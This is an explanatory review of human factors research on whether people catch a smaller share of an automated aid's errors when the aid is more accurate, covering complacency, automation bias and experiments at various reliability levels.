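# How the accuracy of an automated aid affects whether people catch its errors

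## What it means to catch an aid's errors

An automated aid does part of a person's job while that person remains responsible for the result. Examples include an instrument that monitors an aircraft's engines and warns the crew, and a language model that drafts a contract for a lawyer to check. No aid is always right, so a person usually supervises its output. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have tested this safeguard in the laboratory since the early 1990s. Several have reported that people often catch a smaller share of an aid's errors when its accuracy, the share of its outputs that are correct, is 90% than when it is 75%.

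### Four outcomes of a review

Suppose Ana and Ben each review 1,000 invoices that a program has labeled "pay" or "hold". Ana's program is 75% accurate, so 250 of its labels are wrong. Ben's is 90% accurate, so 100 are wrong. Both of them can check a label by opening the invoice and the order behind it. If Ana catches 150 of her program's errors and Ben catches 40 of his, the detection rate, or the share of the aid's errors that the person notices, is 60% for Ana and 40% for Ben.

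The detection rate covers only the labels that were wrong. Ana also handles 750 correct labels, and she can go astray there too. Her week might look like this:

| | Ana keeps the label | Ana changes the label |
|---|---|---|
| Label wrong (250) | Error missed: 100 | Error caught: 150 |
| Label right (750) | Correct output accepted: 720 | Correct output changed: 30 |

The 30 labels in the last cell are false corrections, which are labels the program got right and Ana changed to wrong ones. They count toward the remaining errors, the wrong results left after the review. Ana has 130 remaining errors in total. An invoice label has only two possible values, so changing a wrong label always corrects it. But a reviewer who spots a mistake in a contract or a medical diagnosis can replace it with a different mistake.

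Ana's 100 missed errors are of two kinds. Sometimes the program passed a faulty invoice and she paid it. At other times the program put a good invoice on hold and she left it there. In *Automation*, a report to NASA on five studies of decision aids, the psychologist Skitka calls the first kind an omission error, in which a person misses a problem because the aid failed to detect it. The second is a commission error, in which a person follows the aid's instruction without verifying it, or despite other evidence against it.

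Papers define omission errors differently. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, describe an error of omission as a failure to act on an accurate signal. If Ana ignored a correct "hold", that would be an omission error by their definition and a false correction in the table above. Skitka's definitions suit the question of caught errors better because they sort a person's misses by what the aid got wrong.

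Some kinds of aid failure can harm people's performance more than others. In an experiment in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, people diagnosed faults in a simulated process-control system with an aid that was right on several trials in a row, then unexpectedly gave either no advice or wrong advice. Both failures made diagnosis slower and less accurate and increased workload, but wrong advice reduced accuracy much more. Missing advice may be easier to notice than a missing alarm, so the result applies only loosely to omission errors.

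### What "accuracy" counts

Older studies mostly use "reliability" where newer ones use "accuracy", and either word can refer to different percentages. In monitoring experiments, where a person and an aid watch the same system, the percentage is often the share of malfunctions that the aid reports. In advice experiments, it is usually the share of recommendations that are right. Collins, in *Human-AI collaboration*, discusses an advice experiment on hiring in which participants read in the instructions that the AI's recommendations on whether to interview a candidate were correct in about 75% of cases, or 85% in another version.

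The two measures can rank the same pair of aids in opposite orders. For example, two engine monitors might each classify 1,000 readings, of which 20 show a real malfunction.

| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Malfunctions reported, out of 20 | 15 | 18 |
| False alarms | 0 | 60 |
| Share of malfunctions reported | 75% | 90% |
| Share of alarms that are right | 100% | 23% |
| Share of all readings judged correctly | 99.5% | 93.8% |

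A monitoring study would describe A as the 75% aid and B as the 90% aid. But A is more accurate when counted over all readings, and more than three in four of B's alarms are false. How often the supervisor encounters an error also depends on what the percentage is counted over. Monitor A is wrong 5 times in 1,000 readings, whereas Ana's program, also a "75%" aid, is wrong 250 times in 1,000 invoices.

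Skitka's first study shows how a single aid can have several reliability figures. Eighty students flew simulated flights on a desktop computer. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target and responded to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone or the aircraft passing a waypoint. Half of them had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. It stayed silent on 6 of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on another 6. Skitka therefore reports that the aid was 94% reliable in notifying people of events, 94% reliable in the instructions it gave, and 88% reliable across all events. All three figures are correct, so the aid could seem more or less reliable than a "90%" aid from another laboratory, depending on which figure one used.

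"Detection" needs the same care, because a person can catch many of an aid's errors without concluding that the aid has got worse. In *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared aids that started out 75% and 90% reliable, the same figures as in the claim, but they measured whether the 60 participants noticed that an aid had become less reliable over a run of trials.

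### Complacency and automation bias

Two terms turn up wherever people miss an aid's errors, and they have different histories.

The concept of complacency came from aviation. In April 1976 NASA opened a confidential system where anyone in American aviation could report events that seemed to threaten safety. Billings, Lauber and colleagues (1976), in *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System Quarterly Report Number 76-1*, counted 1,464 reports in the first three months, most of them from aircrew and air traffic controllers. They warned that increasing automation, in the air and on the ground, had created human problems, and that people might not yet fully understand how serious these could become. They mentioned warning and alerting functions in particular. One report in their appendix described a five-minute failure of radar data processing at the Miami control centre. The indicator that should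 have alerted controllers to a frozen display also failed, so the screens still looked normal. In its reporting system, NASA came to define complacency as a self-satisfied state of mind that can lead to a lapse of vigilance and is based on an unjustified assumption that the system is in order.

A state of mind is hard to measure, so Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) counted the failures people detected. They presented their results as the first empirical evidence that automation-induced complacency affects performance, though the aid's reliability made no difference when monitoring was people's only task. Later definitions focus more on behaviour. According to Merritt and colleagues, most of them share three elements: a person monitors an automated system, the monitoring falls below some normative rate, and performance suffers as a result.

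Researchers disagree about that last element. Some hold that one can infer complacency only when an error has occurred. Merritt and colleagues consider this somewhat circular, because it makes an assumed consequence of complacency part of the definition. Others would compare how often a person looks with how often an ideal monitor would look, regardless of the outcome. If Ben opens one invoice in ten, and the stakes and his other duties justify no more than that, he will miss most of the program's errors without being complacent. His low detection rate describes the result of his work, so anyone who calls him complacent must first state a standard that he fell short of.

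Automation bias is a tendency to follow an aid instead of searching for evidence oneself. The concept came out of research on decision aids in the 1990s, much of it by Skitka and her collaborator Kathleen Mosier. In the flight simulation, Skitka told everyone in the aided group that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and the map were always right. During six events, the aid's instruction contradicted those instruments, which were on the same screen. Participants still followed the aid in 3.92 of the six events on average, and 23% followed it all six times.

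Complacency and automation bias occur at different moments in the work. A complacent crew member goes too long without looking at the engine gauges, while one with an automation bias acts on an engine warning without checking the gauges, or against what they show. The terms overlap in the omission error, which Skitka counts as automation bias and a complacency researcher would attribute to poor monitoring. Counting missed errors cannot show which description fits, but eye tracking can help. Merritt and colleagues cite studies in which operators who missed an aid's failures had looked less at the part of the screen that showed the automated process.

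### Why the claim is surprising, and what does not follow from it

The claim implies that an aid's accuracy changes the behaviour or the success of the person checking it, so one cannot measure a reviewer's detection rate with one aid and assume it will hold with a better one. Otherwise, one might expect Ana and Ben, who are equally able, to have the same detection rate. Ben's might even be higher, because he has fewer errors to find and could spend longer on each doubtful invoice. A manager who had watched Ana catch 60% of errors and expected the same of Ben would predict that he misses 40 in his week, but he misses 60.

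Another possible reason, besides laxity, is that Ben's 100 errors are harder to see than Ana's 250, because a better program may get all the easy invoices right and fail only on the awkward ones. Experimenters can rule this out by showing every group the same errors. Skitka did so when she compared people who had the aid with people who had none. Both groups faced the same six events that the aid failed to announce, and nobody in either group received a prompt for them. The aided group missed 2.44 of the six on average and the unaided group 0.18. (In her discussion she gives the aided group's accuracy on these events as 65%, although 2.44 misses in six would make it 59%.) The difficulty of the events cannot explain a gap of that size.

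In the same experiment, people with the aid got a better final result despite a lower detection rate. The aid made them much worse at noticing what it left out, but they responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, against 83.68 for the unaided group. They did better overall because they responded correctly to 83.03 of the 88 events that the aid handled properly, against 71.85 for the unaided group. Skitka compared an aid with no aid, not two levels of accuracy, but a higher detection rate doesn't mean fewer final errors for Ana and Ben either. Ana catches a larger share of her program's mistakes than Ben does, but she finishes with 130 wrong invoices, while Ben's program made only 100 mistakes before he checked any.

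Ben could still lose that advantage through false corrections, because his program gives him 900 correct labels that he could wrongly change, while Ana's gives her 750. *Leaving money on the table* reports an experiment in which 127 people had to decide whether a signal was present, with and without a diagnostic aid. With the aid, they always did worse than they would have by making the best use of it, and the gap was largest when the aid was most reliable. They relied on the aid too little, and did not rely on it more as it improved. A study that counted only the errors people caught would have missed that loss.

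## Monitoring experiments that varied accuracy

Much of the evidence on accuracy and caught errors comes from simulated cockpits, in which a computer monitors engine gauges and a person must catch whatever it misses. The best known of these experiments, published by Parasuraman and colleagues in 1993, mainly compared an aid whose reliability stayed constant with one whose reliability kept changing. The difference between low and high reliability was not statistically significant, although other researchers often cite the experiment as evidence that people supervise a more reliable aid less well. Later experimenters compared low and high reliability directly, with mixed results.

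### The simulated cockpit

The 1993 paper's 40 participants took part in two separate experiments, 24 in the first and 16 in the second, according to *Multi-Task Performance in Computer-Aided Systems*, a review by Singh, Singh and colleagues. The review's first author also worked on the 1993 paper. The fullest account of the first experiment is in an earlier technical report, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, by Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992).

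The 24 participants, aged 19 to 43, did three tasks at once in separate windows on one monitor. They used a joystick to keep a drifting target symbol in the centre of its window. They also kept two main fuel tanks at a set level by pumping fuel from supply tanks, using pumps that occasionally stopped working for a minute. The third task was to watch four temperature and pressure gauges, and the computer did most of this monitoring.

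Each gauge's pointer normally fluctuated around the middle of the scale. Sixteen times in every ten minutes, at unpredictable intervals, one of the pointers began to fluctuate around a different position, which counted as a malfunction. If the computer detected the fault, a red warning light came on and the computer corrected it within four seconds. If the computer missed it, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to press the key for that gauge before the fault cleared by itself. A correct key press sent the pointer straight back to the centre. A participant who missed the fault got no such feedback and could easily remain unaware of it.

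The computer's reliability, meaning the share of malfunctions it detected, stayed constant for half of the participants. For some of them, it detected 14 of the 16 malfunctions (87.5%), and for the others, 9 of the 16 (56.25%). For the other half of the participants, reliability alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. Everyone completed four 30-minute sessions. For the last 20 minutes of the fourth session, the experimenters turned off the computer's detection to simulate a complete breakdown.

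The experimenters told participants to focus on tracking and fuel because the computer would handle the gauges. They also said that the computer was not completely reliable, and that participants had to supervise it and respond to any malfunction it missed. A participant who rarely looked at the gauges was therefore following the first instruction at the expense of the second.

### Constant against variable reliability

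Participants whose computer had constant reliability detected about 33% of the malfunctions it missed, while those whose computer alternated between two levels of reliability detected about 82%. The groups did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes, but they did in every ten-minute block after that. When the computer stopped detecting malfunctions entirely, the constant-reliability group improved but still did not reach the other group's level.

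Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted this pattern in their 1992 report. They drew on the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of premature cognitive commitment, which holds that people form a fixed attitude to a device when they first encounter it, and that the attitude hardens if the device behaves the same way each time. Operators would therefore soon stop questioning a computer that always misses the same number of malfunctions, but would keep questioning one whose accuracy rises and falls. The gap that grew from a roughly equal start fits this prediction, but the evidence is indirect because it consists of key presses, not the attitudes that the theory is about.

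The difference of almost 50 percentage points between the groups came from the changes in reliability over time. The two groups had detected malfunctions about equally well when they monitored the gauges manually, so the variable-reliability group was not just better at the task. It also did not gain its accuracy by responding more slowly, and its computers were no worse on average. Over any 20 minutes of normal operation, an alternating computer overlooked nine malfunctions, two in one block and seven in the other. The computers in the constant-reliability group overlooked either four or fourteen, which also averages nine if the two subgroups were the same size.

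In the second experiment, the 16 participants had only the gauges to watch. They detected nearly all of the computer's failures, and changes in its reliability made no difference. People could evidently see the malfunctions well enough when they had nothing else to do. But because scores were close to 100%, a small effect of reliability could not have shown up, so the experiment does not rule one out for harder monitoring tasks.

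### What the 1993 study found about low and high reliability

Parasuraman and colleagues reported in 1992 that, within the constant-reliability group, participants whose aid was 56.25% reliable did not differ significantly from those whose aid was 87.5% reliable, a result they called somewhat surprising. This is the comparison that bears on the claim about 75% and 90% accuracy.

The researchers concluded that the frequency of failures could not account for the variable-reliability group's better detection. This was a possible explanation because people who watch for rare signals tend to detect a larger share of them when the signals become more frequent, and the variable group had spells with many failures. But the participants at a constant 56.25% had seven failures in every block, and they did no better than those who had two. Anyone who cites the experiment as showing that higher reliability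 lowers detection therefore contradicts a step in the researchers' reasoning.

Later papers do not clearly separate an aid's level of reliability from its consistency. *Effects of Automation Reliability and Training on Automation-Induced Complacency* (Singh, Tiwari and Singh, 2009) lists the 1993 study among those suggesting that operators are sensitive to different levels of reliability. In a widely read review of how people use automation, Parasuraman and Riley include "automation reliability and consistency" among the factors that affect monitoring. The 1993 experiment is much stronger evidence for an effect of consistency than for an effect of reliability level.

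The lack of a difference between the groups is only weak evidence that reliability has no effect. If the groups were of equal size, only six people worked with the 87.5% computer and six with the 56.25% one. Each person using the 87.5% computer encountered two failures per block, or 20 in the 100 minutes before the breakdown, so a single miss changed that person's detection rate for a block by 50 percentage points. With so few people and failures, a true difference of 15 or 20 points could easily have gone undetected.

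### Experiments that compared several levels

May, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993) followed up on the first study by testing several levels of reliability. People detected a larger share of the failures when reliability was lower, but even at low levels they detected fewer than people who watched the gauges by hand. The researchers therefore found no level of reliability low enough to eliminate complacency. This suggests that people detect a smaller share of failures once any aid takes over the monitoring, as in Skitka's comparison of an aid with no aid, and that the share shrinks further as the aid improves.

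The comparison with manual monitoring is not quite even, because a person without an aid must find every malfunction and so sees more signals and gets more practice in the same ten minutes. Some of the initial drop in detection with an aid might therefore come from the rarity of failures rather than the presence of the aid.

How well people catch an aid's errors may depend on what they know about the aid as well as on its reliability. Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *The impact of context-related reliability on automation failure detection and scanning behaviour*, found that people were more likely to be complacent about a highly reliable aid when they had no explanation for its behaviour. If that is right, two people with equally reliable aids may supervise them differently because only one knows when the aid tends to fail, and reliability alone will not predict how many failures each person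 catches.

Singh and colleagues at Banaras Hindu University in Varanasi, India, ran the largest experiment comparing levels of computer accuracy in the simulated cockpit. They tested 120 people aged 19 to 22, none of them pilots, on the same three tasks. To qualify, participants had to detect at least 60% of malfunctions during ten minutes of manual practice. They then trained with the computer for either 30 or 60 minutes before two 30-minute test sessions. The computer detected 25%, 50% or 87.5% of the malfunctions, with 40 people at each level, and its reliability stayed constant throughout.

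| Malfunctions the computer detected | Computer's failures that people detected (mean) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 59.06% | 34.02 |
| 50% | 45.53% | 36.78 |
| 87.5% | 42.12% | 33.49 |

The average detection rate fell as reliability rose, as the claim predicts. Singh and colleagues describe the effect as significant but do not report the test statistic. Almost all of the drop came between 25% and 50% reliability. From 50% to 87.5%, the detection rate fell by only 3.4 points, about a tenth of the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual scores spread around the average). A difference that small could well be chance. The experiment therefore supports an effect when the computer missed at least half of all malfunctions, but it provides little evidence on whether people would catch fewer errors at 90% reliability than at 75%.

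Individual differences were much larger than the effect of reliability. At every reliability level, some participants detected none of the computer's failures in at least one ten-minute block, so the researchers could not calculate reaction times for all blocks. Longer training did not improve detection. Participants who trained for an hour detected 48.57% of failures, and those who trained for half an hour detected 49.25%. Detection fell from 50.59% in the first session to 47.22% in the second. Within the sessions, however, it rose from the first block to the second before falling in the third, so the results only partly support the researchers' conclusion that detection declined over time.

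The people supervising the 25% computer caught the largest share of its failures but still let through more than four times as many malfunctions as those supervising the 87.5% computer. Out of every 100 malfunctions, the 25% computer missed 75, and its supervisors missed about 31 of those. The 87.5% computer missed 12.5, and its supervisors missed about 7 of those.

### Pilots and the frequency of spacecraft failures

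Marquez and Ramirez's *Level of Automation and Failure Frequency Effects on Simulated Lunar Lander Performance* reports an experiment at NASA's Ames Research Center in which ten instrument-rated pilots landed a simulated spacecraft on the Moon. They flew in a motion simulator, so they could feel some failures as well as see them on the displays. Each pilot flew 32 test landings. For five of the pilots, something failed on 25% of the landings, and for the other five, on 75%. The failure was always either a thruster that stuck on or a radar malfunction that made the readings noisy, and the pilot had to say which it was.

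The researchers kept the automation at 100% reliability and varied how often the spacecraft failed, so the study's 75% and 25% figures are not accuracy rates for the aid. The results bear on the claim only by analogy, in that a person who supervises a more accurate aid also meets fewer errors. The experiment shows how the rarity of failures might affect detection when trust in a faulty aid plays no part.

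The pilots who met failures more often did better. The researchers measured this with d′ (pronounced "d prime"), a statistic that combines a person's hit rate, the share of real failures correctly identified, with the false alarm rate, the share of normal landings on which the person reported a failure:

d′ = Z(hit rate) − Z(false alarm rate)

Z converts each rate into a position on the normal curve. Someone who reports a failure on every landing has a perfect hit rate but an equally high false alarm rate, and so a d′ of zero. A high d′ therefore means that the person can tell failures from normal flight, not just that they report failures readily. The difference in d′ between the two groups was barely significant (p = 0.048, against the usual threshold of 0.05). The groups did not differ in how much evidence they required before reporting a failure.

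The size of the difference is uncertain. Marquez and Ramirez give mean hit rates of 92.5% for the pilots with frequent failures and 87.5% for those with rare ones. But their table lists hit rates of 83% and 78% for the rare-failure group in its two flying conditions, which would average about 80%. Each of the five pilots in that group had only eight failures to find, so one miss lowered a pilot's hit rate by 12.5 points. The researchers trained everyone with failures on half of the landings to avoid setting up different expectations before the test. Any effect of frequency therefore had to develop within the 32 test landings.

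The pilots flew half of the landings by hand and let the autopilot fly the other half. Marquez and Ramirez had expected the pilots to detect more failures when the autopilot reduced their workload. Detection did not differ significantly between the two conditions, though with ten pilots only a large difference would have been significant.

### Attention under competing tasks

The usual explanation for these findings is attention. People with several tasks cannot watch them all at once, so they look most often at the one that most often needs a response. Tracking needs constant responses, but a gauge panel monitored by a computer rarely needs any, and the more accurate the computer is, the less often people find a problem when they check the panel. They therefore shift their attention to other tasks and are looking elsewhere when the computer misses something. Whether this is a mistake or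 a sensible use of limited time depends on how much checking the panel interferes with the other tasks and how serious a missed problem would be.

A moderate difference in how often participants looked at the gauges could explain the large difference in detection rates. Each malfunction that the computer missed lasted ten seconds. Suppose that one glance is enough to recognise it. If a hypothetical participant glanced at the gauges every 30 seconds, a glance would fall within the ten seconds about one time in three, giving a detection rate of 33%, as in the constant-reliability group. A participant who glanced every 12 seconds would catch about 83%, close to the rate for variable reliability.

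Several results support the explanation. People detected nearly everything when the gauges were their only task. In another experiment in their 1992 report, Parasuraman and colleagues had 24 people monitor the gauges manually, and those without the added tracking and fuel tasks responded to malfunctions faster. They were also more accurate, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance and faded with practice. In *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment*, Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues (2019) found that 96 participants detected fewer of an aid's failures when their workload was high. The participants also failed to notice the aid's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms. This makes sense if attention is the limiting factor, because even a false alarm draws a person's eyes to the display, and a miss does not.

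Whether people catch one aid's errors can also depend on the accuracy of another aid. *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025) describes a simulation of air traffic control in which a simple aid highlighted aircraft that might be in conflict, while a more advanced aid did more of the controller's work. People detected fewer of the advanced aid's failures when the highlighting failed too. They seem to have relied on the highlighting to decide where to look, at the expense of supervising the advanced aid. When the highlighting works, it may make the advanced aid easier to supervise.

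Other findings are harder to reconcile with the simple form of this explanation. If people shift attention from the gauges to tracking and fuel management, they should do those tasks better. But in the first experiment, Parasuraman and colleagues found that participants who missed most of the computer's failures were no better at either task than those who caught most of them. At Banaras, reliability had no significant effect on either task. People may have given the extra attention to tasks they were already doing about as well as they could, or they may have used it for nothing in particular. The scores are not enough to tell which happened.

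In the original layout, the gauges were off to one side, so participants might have missed failures just because their eyes were on the tracking window. The review by Singh and colleagues describes follow-up experiments that moved the gauges to the centre of the screen. Detection did not improve, and the reviewers attributed the missed failures to inattention rather than to the pattern of eye movements. If people can look at a pointer without registering that it has shifted, counting glances overestimates how much they check.

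### Three accuracies on one screen

Foroughi and colleagues provide the most direct challenge to the link between accuracy and attention. Their participants each monitored three automated displays at once, which were 70%, 85% and 95% reliable. Eye tracking showed that participants divided their attention about equally among the displays throughout the experiment, and their detection rate was mostly the same at all three levels. If they had shifted attention away from automation that rarely fails, they would have looked less at the 95% display and missed more of its failures.

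Foroughi and colleagues interpret this as system-wide trust, in which people who watch several automated displays form one opinion of the whole system and treat its parts alike. The result is consistent with the idea that detection depends on attention, since equal attention went with roughly equal detection. But it also shows that people do not always adjust their attention to the accuracy of each aid. Most of the earlier experiments gave each participant a single aid, so a person's opinion of the system and opinion of the aid were the same. The work of a nurse or controller who uses half a dozen alarms may be closer to what Foroughi and colleagues studied.

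Their accuracy levels are also closer to those in the claim than the cockpit experiments' levels are. A computer that overlooks three malfunctions in four, like the worst one at Banaras, would be unlikely to stay in use in a real cockpit, and an operator who noticed its record would have little reason to depend on it. Even the best computer in the 1993 study failed once every five minutes on average. Parasuraman and colleagues suggested in 1992 that complacency could limit performance after a complete breakdown even if reliability were between 99% and 100%, but they had not tested such a system. In their experiments, malfunctions came about every 38 seconds, so a computer with 99% reliability would still fail about once an hour. Experimenters who want to study failures that rare have to run very long sessions or give each person a single failure to find.

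Most participants were not pilots, and none had more than a few hours of experience with the computer they supervised. Expertise does not seem to remove the problem, since Singh and colleagues report in their review that experienced pilots were similarly inefficient at monitoring for automation failures in the simulated cockpit. People given an hour of manual training were also no less complacent than those given half an hour. These findings don't cover operators who have used the same aid for months and have had time to see how often it fails.

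## Advice that is right about 75% or 90% of the time

Someone monitoring gauges can miss a computer's failure by looking away for ten seconds. That is less likely with a decision aid, because the user sees every recommendation, has to accept or reject it, and often has the raw data on the same screen. If Ben approves a faulty invoice that the program marked "pay," he either didn't open it, opened it and overlooked the problem, or noticed something odd and followed the label anyway.

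The cockpit results may therefore not carry over. A more accurate aid could still make people compare less carefully, but each recommendation also gives them a new chance to check. In the experiments that come closest to testing the claim, the aid's accuracy mostly has a small effect on whether people catch its errors, and the effect depends on how the aid presents its advice.

### An experiment with exactly these figures

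A direct test would give one group an aid that is right 75% of the time and another group one that is right 90% of the time, show both groups the same errors, and count how many each group catches. A literature search found no such test, though one may exist. Tan and colleagues used both accuracy levels, but to study whether people notice when an aid becomes less accurate.

Their participants inspected smartphone screens for scratches with an automated aid, in 12 scenarios each. They first got used to the aid, usually over 60 trials. In the next 100 trials its reliability either stayed the same or was 5 or 10 percentage points lower, and participants pressed a "Failure" button once they judged that it had declined. The fitted model implies these chances that a typical participant had pressed the button by the last trial:

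| Actual drop in reliability | Aid that started at 75% | Aid that started at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 9% |
| 5 points | 68% | 55% |
| 10 points | 91% | 94% |

People were more likely to report a 5-point drop when the aid had started at 75% than when it had started at 90%, but they were also more than three times as likely to report a drop that had not happened. Calculated from the first two rows, d′, the measure that allows for false alarms, is about 1.0 for the 75% aid and 1.5 for the 90% aid. By this measure, users of the 90% aid were better at telling a real decline from a run of bad luck, although they were less likely to report one.

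Arithmetic may explain part of this. A 5-point drop in accuracy from 90% raises the number of errors by half, from 10 in 100 to 15. The same drop from 75% raises it by only a fifth, from 25 to 30, and is harder to notice among the existing errors. Tan and colleagues suggest that early experience of a reliable aid also makes people demand more evidence before they report a failure.

Participants also verified each of the aid's outputs, so the same task could provide detection rates for single errors at 75% and 90% accuracy, but the published analysis covers only the button. The hiring experiment that compared aids described as 75% and 85% accurate cannot show the effect of accuracy alone, because its instructions also included warmer praise for the 85% aid, as Collins points out.

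### Choosing between two plans at 65% and 90%

Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, came closer to measuring caught errors. Their 193 participants, students and other members of the public, chose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send on each of 120 missions. A map showed each vehicle's route, travel time, fuel use and how easily it could be detected, along with hazards such as thunderstorms that would change those figures. An aid called the Recommender proposed one vehicle as Plan A and the other as Plan B. Participants had a minute to choose, and also had to say whether the information behind the advice was accurate. They got feedback after every mission.

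Half of the participants saw the aid's final scores for each vehicle, which the researchers call medium transparency. The other half, in the high-transparency groups, also saw which hazards the aid counted and how much it added or subtracted for each. If the aid overlooked a thunderstorm, the storm's symbol was missing from the chart, so a participant could find the mistake by comparing the chart with the map.

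The aid was 65% reliable for some participants and 90% for others. Reliability here is the share of missions on which both the plan and the information were right. Sometimes the aid miscalculated but still recommended the better vehicle, so its plans were right more often than these percentages. A participant with the 90% aid saw at most 12 wrong plans in 120 missions.

When the advice was right, people accepted the plan and judged the information correctly 93% of the time with the more reliable aid, compared with 88% with the 65%-accurate aid. Almost all of that difference arose under medium transparency. With the fuller display, the aid's accuracy made no significant difference to how people handled right advice.

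Overall, the share of wrong plans that participants rejected did not differ significantly between the two aids (p = 0.11). In the high-transparency groups, however, participants rejected 76% of wrong plans from the 65%-accurate aid and 65% of those from the 90%-accurate aid, a small to medium effect (d = 0.43). Under medium transparency, participants rejected 67% of the 90%-accurate aid's wrong plans, about the same share as with the 65%-accurate aid.

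This pattern makes the claim hard to generalize. People whose display gave them the most help in finding errors caught a smaller share of them when the aid was 90% accurate than when it was 65% accurate, while people with a plainer display caught similar shares at both levels. A designer who knew only that the aid had improved from 65% to 90% could not predict whether its users would catch a smaller share of its errors.

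The results also don't show that transparency causes the loss, because the effect of accuracy did not differ significantly between the two displays (p = 0.12). The reported p-value for the high-transparency comparison, 0.02, corresponds to a one-sided test, which looks for a difference only in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would give about 0.04. The results are compatible with a modest loss of detection under both displays, or with none under either.

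If the loss is real, harder errors are unlikely to explain it. Ninety missions were identical for both aids, including whether the advice was right, and the researchers found the same or stronger effects when they analysed only those. Participants with the 90% aid also reached correct decisions faster, in an average of 14.3 seconds compared with 17.2 for the other group. Gegoff and colleagues think that people with the better aid looked less closely at the extra information, but they cannot tell from their data whether people did not look at it or looked and did not understand it.

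An earlier experiment that they summarise supports the claim more clearly. Participants managed a simulated swarm of vehicles with an aid that was 70% or 90% reliable. With the 90% aid, they accepted more of both its right and its wrong advice, and accepted more advice without verifying it. Showing the aid's reasoning did not change the effect of reliability. These accuracy levels are close to those in the claim, so this result deserves more weight than a comparison of 50% with 90% would.

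### Rejecting wrong advice without spotting the error

Counting how often people reject wrong advice can overstate how often they detect it. Someone who rejects a third of all advice at random will reject about a third of the wrong advice without detecting that it is wrong.

*Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) reports two online experiments in which psychology students steered a simulated ship to avoid a collision. An aid called Caskade advised them to turn left, turn right or stay on course. It recommended a turn on 32 trials. In the first experiment, with 72 students, 28 of those recommendations were right. In the second, with 56 students, 24 were right.

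| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Turn advice that was right | 87.5% | 75% |
| Right turn advice that people followed | 72% | 75% |
| Wrong turn advice that people followed | 68% | 57% |

Students therefore rejected 32% of the wrong advice from the better aid and 43% from the worse one, as the claim predicts. Pharmer and colleagues did not test this difference, and there are good reasons not to attribute it to accuracy. The second experiment placed the errors on harder problems: five of the eight fell among the 12 hardest and none among the nine easiest. On the hardest problems, students were less willing to follow the aid even when it was right. Some of the extra rejections may therefore reflect doubts about difficult cases rather than a closer watch on a less accurate aid. (The paper's separate figures for wrong left-turn and right-turn advice, 45.9% and 53.8%, cannot average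 57%, so the second experiment's rate is uncertain too.)

How often people follow wrong advice also varies for reasons other than the aid's accuracy. In a previous experiment with Caskade, the aid was right 87% of the time, about as often as in Experiment 1. Yet participants followed its wrong advice on 85% of occasions, 17 percentage points more than in Experiment 1. That difference is larger than the 11-point gap between the 87.5% and 75% aids.

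In Experiment 1, students rejected 28% of the correct advice and 32% of the incorrect advice, a difference that was not significant, so they were hardly separating good advice from bad. Many were applying a rule the researchers had taught them, which was generally to turn right and pass behind the other ship. Students followed 82% of correct advice to turn right but only 61% of correct advice to turn left. A student who always turned right would reject all incorrect advice to turn left without evaluating it, but would also wrongly reject correct advice to turn left.

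In Experiment 2, students rejected wrong advice significantly more often than right advice (43% vs. 25%). But comparing accuracy levels requires both rejection rates from each group, because a less accurate aid may only make people more willing to reject any advice, right or wrong.

### Telling a good aid from a bad one

An aid's accuracy can affect how people treat its advice only if they can keep track of which aid they are using. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, using a much simpler task. University students had two seconds to decide whether a shape was closer to a circle or an ellipse, while an on-screen character suggested an answer. One character was right 82% of the time and another 50%.

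In the first experiment, each of 36 students worked with one aid per session. With the 82% aid, they judged significantly more shapes correctly when its suggestion was right than when it was wrong, but with the 50% aid the difference was not significant. Students therefore did better when the 50% aid was wrong than when the 82% aid was wrong, which Zhang and colleagues interpret as complacency towards the more accurate aid.

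The experiment may understate that effect. Before the analysis, the researchers removed four students who got fewer than half of the difficult shapes right when the 82% aid was wrong, because they judged that these students were not engaged in the task. But the most complacent users would also score this low, so excluding people for missing those errors makes the remaining group look more vigilant than the full one.

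This comparison is also very different from one between 75% and 90%. With two possible answers, a 50% aid is no better than a coin toss, so it makes sense to ignore it. People who ignore an aid cannot be misled by it, so they can score well on the cases it gets wrong without checking anything. With a 75% aid, people have reason both to use the advice and to question it.

The second experiment, with another 36 students, randomly mixed trials using each of the two aids with unaided trials. Wrong suggestions still reduced accuracy on difficult shapes, but the reduction no longer differed significantly between the two aids. Zhang and colleagues suggest that students could not easily tell the aids apart under time pressure and instead judged each suggestion individually. Foroughi and colleagues found something similar with three monitoring displays on one screen. People may need steady experience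 with a single aid before its accuracy changes how they treat its errors.

### What overall accuracy conceals

Several experiments at nearby accuracy levels report how many decisions people got right in total, which says surprisingly little about the errors they caught.

In *Effects of Decision Type and Aid Accuracy on User Performance* (Mahoney and Houpt, 2019), students sorted bars on a screen into short ones to keep and long ones to reject, as if inspecting goods in a factory. The researchers analysed data from 44 of them. An aid that was 80% or 95% accurate suggested answers. In one version of the task, students saw the aid's suggestion and then chose "short" or "long" themselves. In the other, they pressed a key to agree or disagree with it.

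| Students' overall accuracy | 80% aid | 95% aid |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the answer, easy bars | 85.3% | 91.4% |
| Choosing the answer, hard bars | 78.7% | 86.5% |
| Agreeing or disagreeing, easy bars | 82.7% | 93.0% |
| Agreeing or disagreeing, hard bars | 77.5% | 89.3% |

Students got a better final result with the 95% aid in all four conditions. But the 93.0% of bars sorted correctly in the right-hand column could come from people who caught none of the aid's errors and wrongly overrode about 2% of its right suggestions, or from people who caught every error and overrode about 7% of the right suggestions. We therefore can't tell from the table which aid had more of its errors caught.

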